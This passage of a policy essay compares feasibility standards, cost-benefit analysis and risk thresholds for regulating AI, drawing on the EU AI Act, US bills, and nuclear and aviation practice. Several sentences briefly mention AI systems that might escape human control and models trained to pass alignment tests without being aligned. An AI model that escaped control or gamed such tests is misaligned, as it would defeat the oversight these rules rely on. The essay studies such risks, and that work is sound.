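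The same reasoning applies to AI, they argue, because the most useful systems may also be among the riskiest. A system that improves medical triage or reduces bias in lending is used where mistakes do serious damage, but if safeguards make it too expensive to sell, the public loses the benefit. Reasonableness can also be stricter than AFAP alone, since a system's risks may outweigh its benefits even after the provider has reduced those risks as far as possible.

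They suggest ALARP as a compromise and don't propose giving cost and risk equal weight. If a safeguard costs C and prevents expected harm worth B, a cost-benefit test requires it when C < B. ALARP requires it unless C > kB, where k is well above 1 and, in some versions, rises with the size of the risk. AFAP, read narrowly, requires it whatever C is. For example, if a safeguard costs €3 million and prevents €1 million of expected harm, a provider could refuse it under a cost-benefit test but not under AFAP. Under ALARP, the provider must install it if k is 5 but may refuse if k is 2. ALARP's basic test, gross disproportion, doesn't set a value for k, so what it requires is also open to dispute.

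The main objection to a reasonableness standard is that it leaves this room for argument. Engineers would have to decide, before a system is in use, how much danger or discrimination its benefits can justify, and their employer saves money if they are lenient. Even judges, who have the constitutional authority to weigh harms against benefits, find it difficult. A blunt duty to do everything possible might at least discourage companies from settling every doubt in their own favor.

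Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection but answer that AFAP only hides the value judgement. Risk reduction has to stop somewhere, and if it stops at the "state of the art", the decision about where to stop passes to standards bodies full of industry insiders and to the big technology companies whose practice others copy. In January 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, and they say it did this to keep up with OpenAI. They want the law to resolve uncertainty in favor of caution, give affected groups a say and put a public regulator in charge of guidance.

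The first part of this answer is convincing, but the rest depends on institutions that the final Act only partly provides. The Commission must issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 9, but negotiators dropped the clause about involving outside experts and stakeholders. Without outside scrutiny, a reasonableness test leaves the company to decide whether its own measures are reasonable. The test's one clear advantage over AFAP would be that the company could record its cost-benefit reasoning openly, where a regulator could challenge it.

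### Does the final text allow for cost?

Legal scholars disagree about the role of cost-benefit analysis in the EU AI Act. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets Article 9(5) as an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, under which a provider may stop reducing risk when the burden of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers 2025) criticizes the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Supporters of a full cost-benefit reading point out that the legislators removed "as far as possible", left "acceptable" undefined and listed support for innovation among the Act's aims.

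None of the readings that allow cost to be considered fits the wording of Article 9(5) particularly well. "Technically" narrows "feasible", and the negotiators left out Parliament's clause on weighing benefits. In the cotton dust case, the court held that even "feasible" on its own ruled out a cost-benefit test, although that decision has no authority in Europe. Article 9(3) provides a better basis for considering cost, because a provider could argue that it cannot "reasonably" mitigate a risk that it can reduce only at grossly disproportionate expense.

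Many companies will look for an answer in EN 18228, a technical standard that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so providers must make the hardest judgement themselves. According to VDE, the standard ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and user information and training last, much as OSHA prefers ventilation to respirators.

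The draft's definition of "state of the art" may matter more. A note to the definition equates the term with what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice" and says it need not include research still at an experimental stage. If regulators measure technical feasibility this way, Article 9 could require less innovation than the American test, which lets OSHA rely on equipment that firms have yet to refine. The wording may still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment until 11 November 2026.

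Providers of many high-risk systems were due to comply with Article 9 from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

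The amendments narrowed the scope of Article 9 without changing its wording. It no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machinery. The Commission may also limit how it applies to other products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. If medical devices qualify, the AFAP definition that protects a device's usefulness could replace Article 9(5) for an AI diagnostic tool.

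### The American measures

The main American measures on frontier AI take other approaches. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It defines how large a catastrophe must be, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but developers set their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The law has neither a feasibility standard nor a cost-benefit test. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used a reasonableness standard, barring the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then rewrote the act to follow California's law.

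*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. On this description, the regulator's power to block a model depends on how dangerous the model is, not on what its developer can achieve or afford.

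## Whether a feasibility test would suit frontier AI

A regulator deciding how much safety to require of frontier developers could use a feasibility test, cost-benefit analysis or a risk threshold, which bars any activity whose risk exceeds a preset level. An invented example shows how they differ. Five developers could each install a safeguard for $1 billion a year. The safeguard would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would cause $10 trillion in losses, equivalent to about 1.5 million deaths at OSHA's value of $6.8 million each. Nobody knows how well it works, and estimates of the reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

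The expected benefit is then between $100 million and $100 billion a year, against a total cost of $5 billion. The safeguard is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 1 in 2,000, a figure well inside the estimated range. An analyst can still get an answer by assuming how likely each part of the range is. If each tenfold step is equally likely, the average benefit is about $14.5 billion and the rule passes, even though the safeguard has a 57 percent chance of not being worth the money. But that assumption is a guess, and a more pessimistic one about the safeguard would reverse the result. Under a feasibility standard, the regulator skips this calculation and asks whether the developers can pay.

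Now suppose that no known safeguard works and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year. A regulator applying a feasibility test has nothing to require, so development continues. A rule capping the annual risk at 1 in 10,000 would forbid development. A cost-benefit analysis could also lead to a ban, if the benefits to society were worth less than the $100 billion a year in expected harm.

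| | Safeguard of uncertain value | No safeguard works | Safeguard becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility test | Developers must install it if they can pay | Development continues | Developers must buy more safety, if more exists |
| CBA | Depends on the assumed probabilities | Development stops if expected harm exceeds its benefits | Worth requiring if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 1 in 20,000 |
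| Risk threshold | Developers must install it if they would otherwise exceed the threshold | Development stops if the risk exceeds the threshold | The permitted risk stays the same |

### Fixing the acceptable risk in advance

Other dangerous industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want AI companies and regulators to start using risk thresholds too. A company that sets its limit before estimating the risk can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. It can also choose how to meet the limit, which gives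 it a reason to invent cheaper safeguards.

Estimating the risk is hard because there are few incidents to learn from, and because the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody estimates the total directly. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would work out which model abilities could push the risk past the threshold, then test for those abilities, which is easier than measuring risk.

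Somebody still has to choose the risk threshold. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, and the accepted limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic cost-benefit analysis to set the level, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. So setting a threshold still requires weighing costs and benefits, but people can do this before any company has a finished model to defend.

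METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that show how hard it is to tell whether a model is below a threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

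More access would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

In the invented example, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 also falls inside the range of uncertainty, so the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. The developer can't release the model if it must show that the risk is below the threshold, but it can if the regulator must show that the risk is above it. Much of a threshold's apparent strictness comes from putting the burden of proof on the developer, and Congress could also put it there in a law based on CBA.

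In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something close to this kind of approval system. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and that let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. This view assumes that good enough safeguards exist or soon will. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is more than a feasibility standard would require.

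### Counting what regulation costs

CBA is the only one of the three methods that always requires a regulator to consider what people lose when a rule delays a useful product. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), gives examples from other fields. One study found that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of apps off Google's app store and cut the value consumers got from apps by about a third. Quality requirements in nuclear plants have raised the cost of concrete by an estimated 23 percent and the cost of steel by 41 percent. Under a feasibility standard, a regulator would take such losses into account only if they threatened the industry.

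The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that favors light regulation, takes the argument further. In 2025 comments to the White House, it argued that regulators who act early may impose costs they can't reverse, while those who wait can learn from experience. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which barred most federal rules on passenger safety until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, and regulators collected flight data while the industry grew. For AI, ICLE would rely mainly on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products.

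The spaceflight comparison works poorly for catastrophic risk. Passengers had agreed to the danger, and the Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to protect everyone else. An AI catastrophe might kill many people who never agreed to the risk. Option value can also favor early regulation. ICLE cites a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on irreversible environmental damage. Their reasoning supports delaying whichever step is irreversible. Regulators can repeal a bad rule, even if some of its effects last, but they can't undo a catastrophe. ICLE's case is much stronger for ordinary uses of AI, where mistakes are smaller and regulators can learn from them.

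### How a cost-benefit test would reach an American AI rule

An American CBA of an AI rule would count the benefits lost to slower AI development as costs and the disasters prevented as benefits. Whether an agency could base the rule on that analysis would depend first on Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that an agency would need a new statute before it could require approval for AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. If Congress copied the wording of OSHA's statute, the cotton dust decision suggests that the agency could not use CBA to set the limit. Congress could instead require CBA or write a risk threshold into the law.

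The agency would then draft the rule and, if its economic effects were large enough, a CBA. The federal bills described earlier would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, where presidential orders on CBA apply. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, would review both documents and negotiate changes. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during this review. Many CBAs are short, and agencies often write them after making the main decisions, so the analyses give OIRA little basis for demanding a different limit. A president who wants a strict rule can usually get it through review.

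Opponents of an AI rule could sue after public comment. A court may strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has not explained its choices, but judges rarely redo the analysis. They have upheld a financial data rule whose benefits the agency described only in words. An AI rule might therefore survive a challenge without a precise figure for the chance of catastrophe, if the regulator explained why nobody can measure it. This would be harder if Congress had listed the costs and benefits to consider.

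Two changes since mid-2024 make this path less certain. After *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what an unclear AI statute means, although the ruling did not replace the "arbitrary and capricious" test. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the cost of new rules. Such an order limits costs regardless of benefits, so even if the hypothetical safeguard brought $100 billion in benefits, an agency would have to find $5 billion in savings elsewhere.

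CBA is therefore unlikely to stop an AI rule that has strong political support, but it could give a hostile administration a reason to weaken one. Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that Congress had passed little on AI by November 2026, though Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Time may be a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and preparing a detailed CBA would slow it further.

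### Masur and Posner's objections applied to AI developers

A large advantage of a feasibility test is that the regulator can act without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. It could find out what the most careful developer does and require the others to do the same. Amodei describes a voluntary version, in which companies copy a rival's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, which is some evidence that other large developers could too. Koessler and colleagues list "best available technology" among the possible tests of acceptable risk but don't develop it into a rule for AI.

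Applying Masur and Posner's objections to AI developers requires inference. Their objection that an agency can change the result by redefining the industry becomes stronger. Suppose two of the five developers in the example have yearly revenues of $100 billion and the others have $20 billion, $5 billion and $500 million. The safeguard costs each of the richest two 1 percent of its revenue and the poorest 200 percent. Under OSHA's test, an agency might treat the loss of one developer in five as either the failure of a marginal firm or a threat to the industry's competitive structure. If the agency defined the industry as all software companies, the same failure would hardly matter.

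A law can reduce this problem by covering only developers who train very large models. O'Keefe and Frazier note that training with 10^26 operations, a common legal cutoff, cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so any company that crossed it had plenty of money. The cutoff becomes a worse guide to wealth as computing gets cheaper, which is why California's vetoed SB 1047 added a minimum training cost. Even with that minimum, a company that can spend $100 million once may be unable to spend $1 billion every year.

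The objection that strictness should not depend on wealth is harder to judge for frontier AI. A plating shop's profits have no bearing on how dangerous chromium is, but a developer with more money can usually train a more capable model, so stricter rules for richer developers would match the risk to some extent. But O'Keefe and Frazier point out that newer "reasoning" models have loosened the link between training compute and capability. A feasibility test would work worst for a poorly funded developer with a dangerous model. OSHA's financial measures would also work badly for a company funded by investors, since it may have no profits to compare with the cost of compliance. Such a company could even make itself look unable to afford safety by spending all its money on chips.

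Existing estimates suggest that reporting duties would cost large developers far less than they can afford. City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) estimated that complying with an early version of the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $500 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $1.4 million, while the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. The estimate is weak evidence because it came from asking language models to read the bill. It also counts only hours of work, not what a developer would lose by delaying or withholding a model.

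Those losses matter when a regulator chooses a limit to replace plant closures. Driesen chose plant closures because of the harm unemployment does. If a frontier developer closed, its engineers could probably find other work more easily than platers could. Customers and investors would lose more, and the country might lose ground to foreign rivals. A regulator could set the limit at the failure of a developer, or at a long delay in releasing models, but neither limit has the same moral basis as preventing mass unemployment. Delay also harms a developer much less when its rivals must wait too, so a 90-day wait might be feasible under an international agreement but ruinous for one company acting alone.

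Falling compliance costs would strengthen Masur and Posner's criticism that feasibility standards can lead to overregulation. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the work of testing models, looking for security flaws and writing reports, though not physical tasks such as guarding a data center. Under a feasibility standard, the savings would let companies afford more safeguards, and the regulator would have to require them even if they achieved little. Under cost-benefit analysis, cheaper safeguards also justify a stricter rule, but the regulator stops when the next safeguard would cost more than its benefits are worth.

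O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI has brought the cost of complying below a set level. This is in effect an economic feasibility test for when to regulate. It would protect small companies from high compliance costs early on. But the progress that lowers those costs may also make models more dangerous, so the rule could take effect only after the danger has appeared.

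The most serious objection to a feasibility standard is that it doesn't tell the regulator when the best available safeguards are too weak to permit the activity. It can push developers to adopt better safeguards, including some still in development, but the remaining risk could include a catastrophe. An AI regulator also may not know whether a safeguard works at all, whereas OSHA could measure chromium in the air and estimate how many cancers would remain at its chosen limit.

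Combining the methods would fix part of this. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement with two risk thresholds. Above the higher one, the activity may not go ahead, and between the two, companies must reduce the risk to ALARP. Koessler and colleagues note that another test could replace ALARP in the middle band. A feasibility test could work there, since a model would still be prohibited if no available measure brought its risk below the upper threshold. But the regulator would need some estimate of the risk to know which band a model was in, and would so lose part of the advantage of a feasibility test, which doesn't require an estimate when used alone.

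### When the harm could fall on everyone

Driesen's concentration principle treats a burden as less serious when many people share it. But the principle depends on how much each person suffers, so it would still give heavy weight to an AI catastrophe that affected everyone, since each person who died would lose as much as someone who dies of cancer. If a billion users shared the $5 billion cost of the hypothetical safeguard, each would pay $5 a year. Driesen would readily prefer that to even a small chance of mass death.

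The fairness arguments also apply to AI, but they support a rule stricter than a feasibility test. Many people who face the danger may gain little from AI and have no job in the industry to protect, like the people downstream of the factory in Waisman's example. They could reasonably object to a rule that lets developers continue merely because nobody knows how to make the product safer.

The benefits of AI can also be concentrated. Amodei gives medicine as a reason for building AI, and if a safety rule delayed a treatment for a fatal disease, some patients would die. Spreading the developers' costs over a billion users would not help those patients. Driesen's principle therefore cannot settle a choice between a small risk of death for everyone and the near-certain death of some patients. A regulator would have to estimate how many people each option would kill, which is a large part of a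 CBA.
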